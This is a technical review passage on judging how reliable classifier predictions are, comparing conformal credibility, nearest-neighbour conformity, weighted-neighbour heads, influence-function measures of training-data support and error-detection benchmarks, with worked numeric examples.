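The guarantee is easiest to use with sets of labels. If a user keeps every label with a p-value above 0.05, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. Gammerman and Vovk stress that this probability is unconditional, meaning it is an average over repeated draws of both the labelled data and the new input. The rate could be 99% for sharp photographs and 70% for blurred ones, and it could also fall below 95% among inputs with a particular credibility.

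Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is at least as high as the p-value of the true label. It is therefore 0.5 or less for at most half of all inputs. When ties are rare and most predictions are right, that share is close to half, and credibility is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, note this even spread for inputs from the same source as the training data.

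A credibility of 0.5 means that half of the calibration examples fit their labels no better than the input fits its best label, so it does not mean a 50% chance of being right. Suppose DkNN labels 990 of 1,000 inputs correctly and there are no ties. About 500 inputs then have a credibility of 0.5 or less, and even if all ten errors are among them, 98% of those predictions are right.

The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes predictions with higher credibility as more likely to be correct. That may be true of a particular score on particular data, but it has to be tested, because the guarantee doesn't imply it.

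Conformal confidence is also easy to misread. Papernot and McDaniel describe it as how likely the prediction is to be correct according to the training set, but it limits errors as a share of all inputs, including those with lower confidence. A wrong prediction can have a conformal confidence of at least 0.97 only if the true label's p-value is 0.03 or less, which happens for at most 3% of inputs, or 30 in 1,000 on average. If 900 of those 1,000 inputs reach this confidence, at most about 3% of the 900 predictions are wrong, but if only 100 reach it, up to 30% could be.

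The guarantee holds for any nonconformity measure. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) considers one that gives every example the same score. All p-values are then 1, so each label set contains every possible label, including the true one. The paper describes such output as useless but never misleading. That is a fair description of the sets, but anyone who took the credibility of 1 for certainty would be misled.

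Even sensible measures can disagree widely. An example in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) predicts the species of an iris from its sepal length, using 24 other plants. All three measures lead to the correct species, with conformal confidences between 92% and 96%. But the credibility is 32% with the distance ratio behind the trust score, 8% with the distance to the species average and 100% with a support vector machine. The distance ratio gives a low value largely because two-thirds of the plants have exactly the same sepal length as another plant and this one does not, which has little to do with whether the prediction is right.

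### Credibility in a reliability diagram

Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless assessed credibility as if it were the probability that a prediction is correct. They used reliability diagrams, which group predictions by score and plot each group's accuracy. If the score is calibrated, the plot follows the diagonal.

Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that softmax confidence at first appears better calibrated than credibility, because its reliability diagrams are closer to the diagonal. But softmax confidence is above 0.8 for almost all test images, whereas credibility scores are spread over more of the range on datasets such as SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They attribute this wider spread to SVHN's larger share of difficult images and consider it an advantage.

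DkNN was 99.1% accurate on MNIST, so a score that equals the chance of being right must average 0.991 there and should be high for almost every image. Credibility spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so it cannot follow the diagonal of a reliability diagram for an accurate classifier. An even spread is also weak evidence of quality, because converting scores to p-values produces it whenever ties are rare. Harder data probably do produce fewer ties, since fewer images have neighbours that all agree, but this would spread the values out even if the score were no better at finding errors.

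A reliability diagram can still show whether accuracy rises with credibility, which is relevant to error detection. Comparing credibility directly with softmax confidence would require the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve of each score, but Papernot and McDaniel reported neither.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

The experiments used small convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 by a grid search and set aside 750 test images for calibration on MNIST and SVHN and 850 on GTSRB. Replacing the softmax prediction with DkNN's barely affected accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

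They then gave the networks inputs unlike the training data. Some were images from other collections, including the letters A to J from NotMNIST, and others were the usual test images rotated by 45 degrees.

| Training data | Images shown | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | rotated MNIST digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
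| SVHN | rotated SVHN digits | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower in every case, which Papernot and McDaniel take as evidence of better calibration on such inputs. But the two columns are on different scales. Suppose 98% of ordinary digits have a softmax confidence above 0.33. Converting a letter's softmax confidence of 0.33 to a p-value would then give about 2%, well below DkNN's 6%. The averages therefore don't show which score separates letters from digits better.

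Card and colleagues did convert softmax probabilities to p-values in this way. They trained networks on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and showed them handwritten digits. The converted softmax score gave most digits low credibility, although a score based on distances to the training examples gave values closer to zero. So the conversion can explain part of a gap like the one in the table.

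When Card and colleagues left out one of seven classes of forest cover from the training data, examples of the missing class had a mean credibility of 0.9 with the softmax score and 0.2 with the distance-based score. Softmax probabilities can be extreme even for an input far from the training data, as long as it is on one side of the class boundary. The two scores came from separately trained networks with different last layers, so differences between the networks may also have contributed to the gap.

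These tests concern out-of-distribution detection, so they don't show how well DkNN detects ordinary errors. Papernot and McDaniel came closer to testing this when they searched for mislabelled test images by looking for those to which DkNN gave a different label from the dataset's with high credibility. The ones they show are either ambiguous or mislabelled, such as an MNIST 4 labelled as a 9 and an SVHN 5 labelled as a 1. Two SVHN images were labelled with a neighbouring digit that had been cropped out. The same search found no mislabelled traffic signs.

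Some apparent confident errors are therefore errors in the test labels, and counting them as DkNN's mistakes makes a good score look worse. But Papernot and McDaniel did not report how many of the high-credibility disagreements were real mistakes by DkNN, so the examples don't give an error rate.

### Neighbour conformity for text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied DkNN to text and used a simpler score called conformity, which is the share of neighbours across all layers that belong to the predicted class. In the cat example, 9 of the 15 neighbours are cats, so the conformity is 0.6. Wallace and colleagues labelled each stored training example with the network's prediction for it, whereas Papernot and McDaniel used the true label. Conformity therefore measures agreement with the network's predictions on its training data,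 including any wrong ones.

Wallace and colleagues tested two kinds of network on six tasks, including judging film reviews as positive or negative. With k = 75, predicting by neighbours never changed the reported accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. They mainly wanted to find the words that matter to a prediction. The usual method removes one word at a time and records how far the softmax confidence falls, but they recorded the fall in conformity instead.

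On film reviews averaging 20 words, conformity marked an average of 3.65 words as important and softmax confidence marked 5.79. The words that only softmax confidence marked were often irrelevant or misleading. In one test, the researchers put "terribly" before words of praise, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked the words of each review from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 with softmax confidence, close to the most negative word, and 7.9 with conformity. Neither temperature scaling of the softmax nor converting conformity to a conformal p-value improved the results.

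Conformity probably produces shorter lists of important words because it is a count. Removing a word always moves the representation a little, but conformity changes only if neighbours with one label replace neighbours with another. This stability can also hide words that matter. When a review praised a film in four separate ways, removing any one of them left conformity almost unchanged, so no word appeared important. Conformity may be similarly insensitive when used to find errors, because many predictions, right and wrong, could have neighbours that all agree. Wallace and colleagues call conformity a better measure of uncertainty than softmax confidence, but they did not test how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones.

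In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words give the answer away because of how people wrote the examples. "Nobody", for instance, is common in contradictions. In their results, conformity usually ranked such words as more important than softmax confidence did. This helps reveal that a network relies on these words, but it also means that neighbours can support a prediction for a bad reason, because they share a giveaway word.

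Among the nearest neighbours, Wallace and colleagues found no training examples that people could interpret as explanations, either for the film reviews or for SNLI. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), later work used conformity to adjust uncertain predictions and to find mislabelled examples.

A recent version of the score uses one set of neighbours instead of one per layer. *NObSP* (2026) defines neighbourhood class purity as the share of the K nearest training examples whose true label matches the prediction. It proposes using purity alongside softmax confidence and treats high confidence with low purity as a warning of overconfidence. With C classes, it interprets a purity near 1/C as a sign that the input is ambiguous. Purity can also fall well below 1/C when nearly all the neighbours belong to another class, and the input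 is then more likely to be misclassified than ambiguous.

### Predicting from weighted neighbours

In DkNN, the neighbours give a second opinion on a network that was trained with a softmax layer. Other classifiers remove that layer and make the neighbours the only source of the prediction. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, did this with a formula from 1964. If d_i is the distance between the representations of the input and labelled example i, the weight of that example is

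$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-d_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a temperature, normally 1. The probability of a class is the sum of the weights of its examples. Training adjusts the representation so that these probabilities are accurate. The labelled examples, called the support set, can be the whole training set or a selection from it.

Suppose the support set has a cat at a distance of 1, another cat at 2 and a dog at 2. Their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so "cat" has a probability of 0.79. The weights also help explain the prediction, because they show how much each example contributed. But they would be the same if all three examples were 10 units further away, so this probability, like softmax confidence and the trust score, can be high for an input far from every example.

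Card and colleagues had already built a similar classifier, with weights that depend on squared distance. Their nonconformity measure avoids this problem because it uses the sum of a class's weights before division by the total, and that sum shrinks as the input moves away from the examples. The experiments with digits and forest cover use this measure as their distance-based score. DkNN's score doesn't shrink in this way because it counts the k nearest examples equally, however far away they are.

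A correct prediction can also have a low sum. Card and colleagues show a pair of wide-legged trousers that their classifier labelled correctly but with low weights, because most trousers in the training data had narrow legs.

Giving up the softmax layer reduced accuracy only slightly. On eight of Card and colleagues' nine datasets, classifiers with and without it were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, and on the ninth the softmax classifier was 1.4 points more accurate. Both kinds were well calibrated, and neither was consistently better calibrated than the other.

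Wang and Sabuncu found larger differences in calibration, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With one network design and the whole training set as support, the gap on a dataset of 200 bird species was 3.3 points, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary softmax layer. On CIFAR-100, the softmax layer had the smaller gap, at 15.4 points compared with 17.7.

Most of the advantage on birds disappeared after temperature scaling. In a version that used one average representation per class as its support set, the gap was 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the softmax layer. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show whether the weighted neighbours rank errors any better.

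Because the explanation and the confidence come from the same weights, a person can see which examples produced a probability. But people usually see only the nearest few, which may not be enough to determine the prediction. Card and colleagues compared the label favoured by the ten nearest examples with the prediction from all the examples. The two agreed for 98% of images in CIFAR-10 but for only 77% of examples in the forest-cover data.

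The shared weights also mean that the examples cannot serve as an independent check on the confidence. Wang and Sabuncu's classifier mistook a barbeton daisy for a sunflower, probably because of its shape and colour, and the support images with the highest weights were also sunflowers. With a separate softmax layer, a disagreement between its prediction and the examples could have warned of a possible error.

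Later work has changed which examples the classifier uses. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023) describes a variant whose nearest neighbours come from a wider range of training environments, which suggests that it relies less on features specific to any one environment. *SIC* (2025) compares each image with a limited number of representative training images per class, so that a person has fewer explanations to review.

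Wang and Sabuncu also measured how much each support example helps or harms a prediction, by removing it and recomputing the loss. This takes no retraining, because the example affects the prediction only through its weight. For the daisy, the most harmful examples were those with the highest weights. Computing the loss requires the true label, so the measure can help diagnose a known error but cannot score a new prediction.

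## Influence-based support: how far a prediction depends on particular training examples

Unlike Wang and Sabuncu's classifier, an ordinary network uses its training examples only during training, so measuring one example's contribution normally requires retraining the network without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Researchers have used them to measure how strongly the training data support a prediction. Support is weak if removing a few training examples would change the prediction.

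### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from statistics into machine learning. Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a labelled example z, and let θ̂ be the parameters after training on n examples. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example is

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

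Reading from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the parameters.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how steeply that loss curves upwards when the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the other training examples offer little resistance.
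- ∇L(z_test, θ̂) turns the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss.

The influence I of a training example z is the rate at which the test loss changes as z gets more weight in training. Removing z lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in the test loss is −I/n. If this change is positive, removing z should raise the loss, which means z was helping.

A model with one parameter is simple enough to check the estimate against the exact answer. Suppose θ is the share of spam among emails that match a certain pattern, and 60 of the 100 such emails in the training data are spam. Under squared error (half the squared difference between θ and the label, 1 for spam and 0 otherwise), the best value is θ = 0.60. The gradient for a spam email is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 and the Hessian is 1, so removing one spam email should change θ by −0.40/100, to 0.596. The exact answer is 59/99,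 which is also 0.596 to three decimals.

The calculation is practical for larger models because the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient is computed only once per test example. Each training example then requires one dot product. Koh and Liang checked the estimates for a logistic regression on MNIST. They took a misclassified digit, removed each of its 500 most influential training images in turn, and retrained the model each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

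The test loss depends on the true label, which nobody knows for a new input. A reliability score therefore has to measure influence on something else, such as the predicted probability. This only requires replacing the gradient of the test loss in the formula with the gradient of that probability.

### Influence compared with similarity

Influence can differ greatly from similarity. In a logistic regression with two classes, labelled −1 and 1, the formula becomes

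$$I=-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^{\top}x)\;x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

where σ is the function that turns a class score into a probability. Only the last factor compares the two inputs. The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example, so examples that the model already fits well have little influence. Suppose a near neighbour of the test input has a correct-label probability of 0.99, and another training example, for which the last factor is half as large, has a probability of 0.60. The two remaining factors multiply to 0.01 for the near neighbour and to 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the other example, which has 20 times the influence.

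The Hessian also matters because, without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image would count as helpful, since pixel values are never negative. But Koh and Liang found that many harmful images share the test image's label. In one case, a training image of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a 7, because the model treated the two images as very different.

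Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, removed between 50 and 3,000 film reviews from a training set and retrained a logistic regression. The predicted probabilities changed more when they chose the reviews by estimated influence on the prediction than when they chose those most similar to the test review. This held for three measures of similarity.

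For a deep network, the influence and nearest-neighbour rankings can be much closer. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, used influence functions to find the training images that most helped a network's prediction, then checked where these ranked among the input's nearest neighbours. For ordinary images, the most helpful examples lay close to the nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer, but for adversarial images they were much further away.

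Cohen and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, a logistic regression on the ranks and distances of the most helpful and most harmful examples. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for telling adversarial images from ordinary ones was between 95% and 99.96% across six kinds of attack, compared with 85% to 97% for a detector built from DkNN's p-values. On CIFAR-100, it scored much higher than the DkNN detector for some attacks but slightly lower for one. The distances to the most helpful examples contributed most to detection. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, they gave an AUROC of 99.8% on their own, compared with 66% for the ranks of the most harmful examples.

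These results provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the researchers discarded every image that the network misclassified without an attack. An adversarial change may move the representation to an unusual place where the nearest neighbours differ from the helpful training examples. An ordinary mistake could instead lie among examples of the wrong class, and those examples might be both its nearest neighbours and its strongest support.

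### Variance under resampled training data

One way to measure support is to estimate how much a prediction would vary if the model had trained on a different sample from the same source. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, estimates this by drawing n examples at random with replacement from the n training examples, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then trains a model on the new sample, repeats the process many times and measures the spread of the predictions. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, replace the retraining with an influence estimate and call the resulting method resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE).

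Let w_i be the number of times example i appears in a new sample and g_i the gradient of its loss. The estimated parameters for that sample are

$$\theta^{*}\approx\hat\theta-\tilde H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)\,g_i$$

where H̃ is the Hessian of the total training loss, with an added term that ensures it has an inverse. RUE draws many sets of counts, computes the prediction for each and reports their variance. An approximate formula for that variance follows in three steps:

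1. If f(x) is the model's output, a small change in the parameters changes it by the gradient ∇f(x) times that change. Example i therefore contributes −(w_i − 1)a_i, where a_i = ∇f(x)ᵀH̃⁻¹g_i.
2. Each count has a variance of 1 − 1/n, and any two counts have a covariance of −1/n. With many examples, the counts behave almost like independent numbers with a variance of 1, so the variance of the output is about the sum of the a_i².
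3. For squared error and for logistic regression, g_i equals r_i∇f(x_i), where r_i is the residual, the prediction for example i minus its true value.

Putting these together gives

$$\hat\sigma^{2}(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^{2}\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x_i)=\big[\nabla f(x)^{\top}\tilde H^{-1}\nabla f(x_i)\big]^{2}$$

The function k measures the similarity between two inputs. Inputs are similar if changing the parameters affects the model's outputs for them in related ways, even if the inputs look different. The score is thus a sum of squared training errors, in which errors on similar examples count most.

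In the spam example, every gradient ∇f is 1 and the Hessian of the total loss is 100, so k is 1/10,000 for every email. The squared residual is 0.16 for each of the 60 spam emails and 0.36 for each of the other 40, for a total of 24. The variance is therefore 0.0024, and the standard deviation is about 0.05. With only ten emails, six of them spam, the standard deviation would be 0.15. With 100 emails, 95 of them spam, it would be 0.02.

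The score is therefore low where the model has many relevant training examples and fits them well. Schulam and Saria call these the density and local fit criteria. A common alternative, the Laplace approximation, has the variance ∇f(x)ᵀH̃⁻¹∇f(x), which depends on density but not on how well the model fits the examples, so it would be 1/100 for both sets of 100 emails.

The formula also shows which errors RUE would miss. With 10,000 emails, 60% of them spam, the standard deviation falls to 0.005, because more data would hardly move the estimate. The prediction "spam" is still wrong 40% of the time, which softmax confidence would show with a value of 0.60. RUE is also unhelpful if a network fits its training data perfectly, because all the residuals are then zero and every input gets a score of zero.

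Schulam and Saria tested error detection on eight regression datasets, which involve predicting a number such as a house price or the strength of concrete. They used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and 20 random splits of each dataset. They counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a threshold, and computed the AUROC at many thresholds. The three baselines were an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around the new input, the Laplace approximation, and a simplified RUE that takes one ordinary training step on each resampled dataset.

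RUE beat all three on most datasets and at most thresholds, but the results varied widely. It separated large errors from small ones well on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, while no method reached an AUROC of 0.56 on one about a power plant. The experiments could not include softmax confidence because regression has no class probabilities.

Schulam and Saria also turned the variances into full probability distributions and compared these with published results for deep ensembles, which train several networks and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. The ensembles gave the true values a higher likelihood than RUE did on all eight datasets. RUE's advantage is that it can assess an already trained model.

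### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Yang and colleagues measure support as a number of examples. For a classifier with two classes, they look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would flip the prediction. Their basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the predicted probability would change if each training example were missing.
2. Sort the examples so that those whose removal would push the probability furthest towards the other class come first.
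3. Go down the list, adding up the estimated changes, until the total carries the probability across the decision threshold, usually 0.5.
4. Return the examples counted so far. If the list runs out first, report that there is no such set.

In the spam example, the probability starts at 0.60 and each spam email contributes −0.004, so the algorithm returns 25 emails. Only 20 are needed, because removing them leaves 40 spam emails out of 80. The estimate for a single email was nearly exact, but each removal increases the effect of the next, and the sum doesn't include this increase.

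A second version of the algorithm is meant to correct for such errors. It updates the parameters as if the whole set had been removed, recomputes the influence of each member and searches them for a smaller set. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on five text datasets: film reviews, tweets (positive or negative), school essays (graded in the top 10% or not), messages expressing joy or sadness, and posts that do or do not contain hate speech. The classifier was always a logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well. Its input was either the words in the text or a vector from BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives results for the second version, with the figure for words first and the figure for BERT vectors second.

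| Dataset | Training examples | Average set size | Set found | Prediction flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 151 / 303 | 78% / 79% | 78% / 72% |
| Essays | 11,678 | 134 / 135 | 12% / 9% | 11% / 8% |
| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | 345 / 327 | 91% / 83% | 91% / 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 / 239 | 67% / 53% | 60% / 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 177 / 569 | 99% / 90% | 91% / 68% |

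The percentages are shares of all test inputs, and the average sizes cover only inputs for which the algorithm found a set. For film reviews, the average set was 2% to 4% of the training data, but many sets had only tens of examples. Removing a set usually flipped the prediction, but for tweets with BERT vectors, about a quarter of the sets did not. For those tweets, the first version returned larger sets than the second (858 examples on average, compared with 569) and flipped more predictions (73%, compared with 68%). Some of the second version's smaller sets were therefore probably too small.

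The essay results show a problem with using set size to rank predictions. The algorithm found no set for about 90% of the essays, so their predictions all tie as the best supported. The classifier was 97% accurate on this dataset, so even if every error were among the remaining 10%, most of those predictions would still be correct.

In one case, the classifier labelled a favourable review of a film about "sex drugs and show tunes" as negative, but would have labelled it positive if a single training review had been removed. That training review called another film a "pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews share some words but express opposite opinions. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such findings to contest a decision. For example, a student whose essay received a low grade from an automatic system might argue that the training essay responsible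 is unrelated to theirs.

The film review and a similar essay example were both errors that depended on a single training example. They were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often weak support goes with an error. Several different sets of training examples may each be enough to flip a prediction, and if training involves randomness, the set found may depend on the random seed.

### What set size adds to the predicted probability

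Yang and colleagues describe set size as correlated with the predicted probability but complementary to it. They support this with scatter plots of set size against the distance of the probability from 0.5. Confident predictions tend to have larger sets, but many moderately or highly confident predictions can be flipped by a small set.

The algorithm itself explains the correlation. It stops when the estimated changes add up to the distance between the probability p and the threshold, so the set size is roughly

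$$k\approx\frac{|p-0.5|}{\text{average change per removed example}}$$

The confidence already gives the numerator. Suppose two reviews each have a predicted probability of 0.90. If the most influential training examples change the first probability by 0.08 each, five of them are enough to flip the prediction. If they change the second by 0.002 each, it takes 200. Any information that set size adds beyond confidence must therefore come from the denominator, which measures how much individual examples affect the prediction.

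The denominator is plausibly informative because single examples matter more where similar training data are scarce or the model fits them badly, and both are signs of unreliability under RUE. But a prediction that depends on a few examples can still be right. If a training set has only five photographs of a rare bird, the classifier may recognise the species correctly, even though removing those photographs would probably stop it from doing so.

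The scatter plots don't show which predictions were wrong, so they cannot settle this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether a small set indicates a fragile prediction. A direct test would take predictions with about the same confidence and check whether those with smaller sets are wrong more often. Without that test, "complementary" means only that set size differs from confidence. The distance in Gogulapati's experiment also differed from confidence, and adding it made error detection worse.

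### Data support from datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues proposed a different way to find these sets in their 2022 work on datamodels. A datamodel predicts what a classifier would output for one particular input, given a list of the examples in its training set. To build one, researchers train the classifier many times on different subsets of the data, record its output for the input each time and fit a function to the results. If the function is a weighted sum with one weight per training example, each weight shows how much its example raises or lowers the output. Researchers can then search for the smallest set of examples whose removal would flip the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues call this set the prediction's data support.

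As Yang and colleagues point out, this approach also works for deep networks, because it measures the effect of changing the data instead of deriving it from a formula that assumes a simple loss. The drawback is the amount of retraining it requires. The recorded outputs also reflect the randomness of training, so a datamodel describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the network in use.

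### Conformal prediction without retraining

Influence functions can also reduce the computation needed for conformal prediction. The original form, full conformal prediction, doesn't need a separate calibration set as DkNN does. For each possible label, it adds the input with that label to the training set. It then leaves out each example in turn, retrains the model, and uses the loss on the left-out example as that example's nonconformity. With N training examples, this takes N + 1 training runs per label.

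In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*, Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) train the model once. They then take the loss on each training example, add the estimated effect of training on the new input, and subtract the estimated effect of training on the example itself. On artificial data with 1,000 training examples and 100 test inputs, this took less than an hour, while full conformal prediction took about five days. With 600 or more training examples, the two methods' p-values differed by less than 0.001.

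Because the scores are approximate, the conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds, but error rates were close to the target in practice. On CIFAR-10, with an error limit of 20%, the label sets missed the true label for 18% to 21% of 100 test images, depending on the model. For most models and datasets, the sets were also smaller than those of three methods that need less computation. Abad and colleagues evaluated only the label sets. Credibility computed from these p-values would be no easier to interpret than DkNN's, and they did not test whether it ranks errors well.

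### How accurate the estimates are in deep networks

All these uses of influence depend on accurate estimates. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a loss with a single lowest point, which is true of regularised logistic regression but not of deep networks. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of retraining and found that they often disagreed. They called the estimates fragile because their accuracy depended on details such as the network's size and how strongly training penalised large weights.

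Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

- Retraining normally starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. A deep network can reach many different solutions, so the starting point matters.
- The extra term that makes the Hessian invertible also keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones.
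- People usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Part of what changes after further training is then due to the extra training and not to the missing example.
- The formula treats the effect of removing data as a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the network would change if it had to fit the removed example less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are now. On MNIST, across five network designs, the correlation between influence estimates and the results of this change was between 0.81 and 0.99, compared with between −0.55 and 0.45 for the results of retraining from scratch.

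This defence works for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled training examples, but helps less with support. A set of examples flips a prediction if removing the set before training would change that prediction, and the estimates are poor at predicting the effect of such removals. The straight-line error also rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples. Flipping sets often contain hundreds of examples, and each resampled dataset in RUE leaves out about 37% of the training data.

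Later work has made the estimates far more accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the random starting point and the order of the training data, so that any difference between two networks comes from the data. They work backwards through every training step to compute the exact rate at which the final output changes with the weight of each example. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

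The result resolves the fragility objection for small removals, but there are still obstacles to using MAGIC for a reliability score. MAGIC is still a linear approximation, so its accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data. They removed examples at random, whereas a flipping set consists of the examples with the largest estimated effects, where errors in the estimates may accumulate. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures do not. Finally, each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For their CIFAR-10 network, each input took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so scoring all 10,000 test images would take more than 100 days.

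Methods that follow the course of training need less computation but have their own errors. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a large error comes from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters at each step. The usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. For the language model GPT-2 at a middle learning rate, the correlation with the true effect was 0.43 for the gradient-descent version and 0.83 for the AdamW version.

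The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and on how many steps follow the one in question. With the new formula, the correlation for a small convolutional network on MNIST was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.09 at the highest. An estimate of support could therefore be good for one network and nearly worthless for another with the same design. Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of the error that needs no retraining. It correlated with the true error at between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help users decide which estimates to ignore.

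### Scoring examples by the uncertainty they remove

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about an input without them. They approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each output, and measure uncertainty as entropy. Removing the examples raises the entropy by half the logarithm of the ratio of the new variance to the old.

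If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of relevant examples, removing two of four examples doubles it and raises the entropy by 0.35. Removing two of 100 raises the entropy by only 0.01. The variance does not depend on labels, so the measure reflects density but not local fit. Ten nearby examples with conflicting labels reduce the uncertainty as much as ten with matching labels.

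Tailor and colleagues tested whether the chosen examples matter by removing them, retraining the network and checking whether it then misclassified the input. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the examples their method chose caused more errors than removing those chosen by the influence-based alternatives, for every number of examples removed. Their method did slightly better than the best alternative on CIFAR-10, but on a language task an influence method did better when few examples were removed.

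Another test compared influence with plain similarity. The researchers added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images a wrong label, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. For each test image with the pattern, they searched for the 50 training images that had caused this mistake. Similarity in the penultimate layer found 98.5% of them and the new method found all of them, but the best influence method found only 5.8%. In Yang and colleagues' logistic regression, influence identified the important examples better than similarity did, but in this deep network it did far worse.

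The removal tests used only inputs that the network had classified correctly, because the aim was to make correct predictions wrong. Removing well-chosen training examples could overturn a correct prediction, so weak support alone does not mean that a prediction is wrong.

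## Example-based scores tested against softmax at finding errors

The direct way to test a reliability score is to rank a classifier's predictions by it and check how close the errors are to the bottom. Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 tested softmax confidence and the trust score this way, but no other neighbour-based score. Larger benchmarks have since tested related distances.

### The trust score on digits and small photographs

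Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) report the clearest numbers in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, which compares softmax confidence and the trust score with ConfidNet, a second network trained to judge the classifier. ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05 for a photograph of a dog, the softmax confidence is 0.90, but ConfidNet should output 0.05. The prediction must be right if the true class's probability is above 1/2, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates its probability from the classifier's late activations.

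The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent. The CIFAR networks were VGG-16, a large convolutional network. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a score helps a user find errors by checking the lowest-scored predictions first. Precision is the share of predictions checked so far that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. A random order gives an AUPR close to the error rate, so the values are not comparable between datasets.

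| Images and network | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: trust score | AUROC: ConfidNet | AUPR: softmax | AUPR: trust score | AUPR: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 47.3 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 36.1 | 33.5 | 45.5 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 92.9 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 48.6 |
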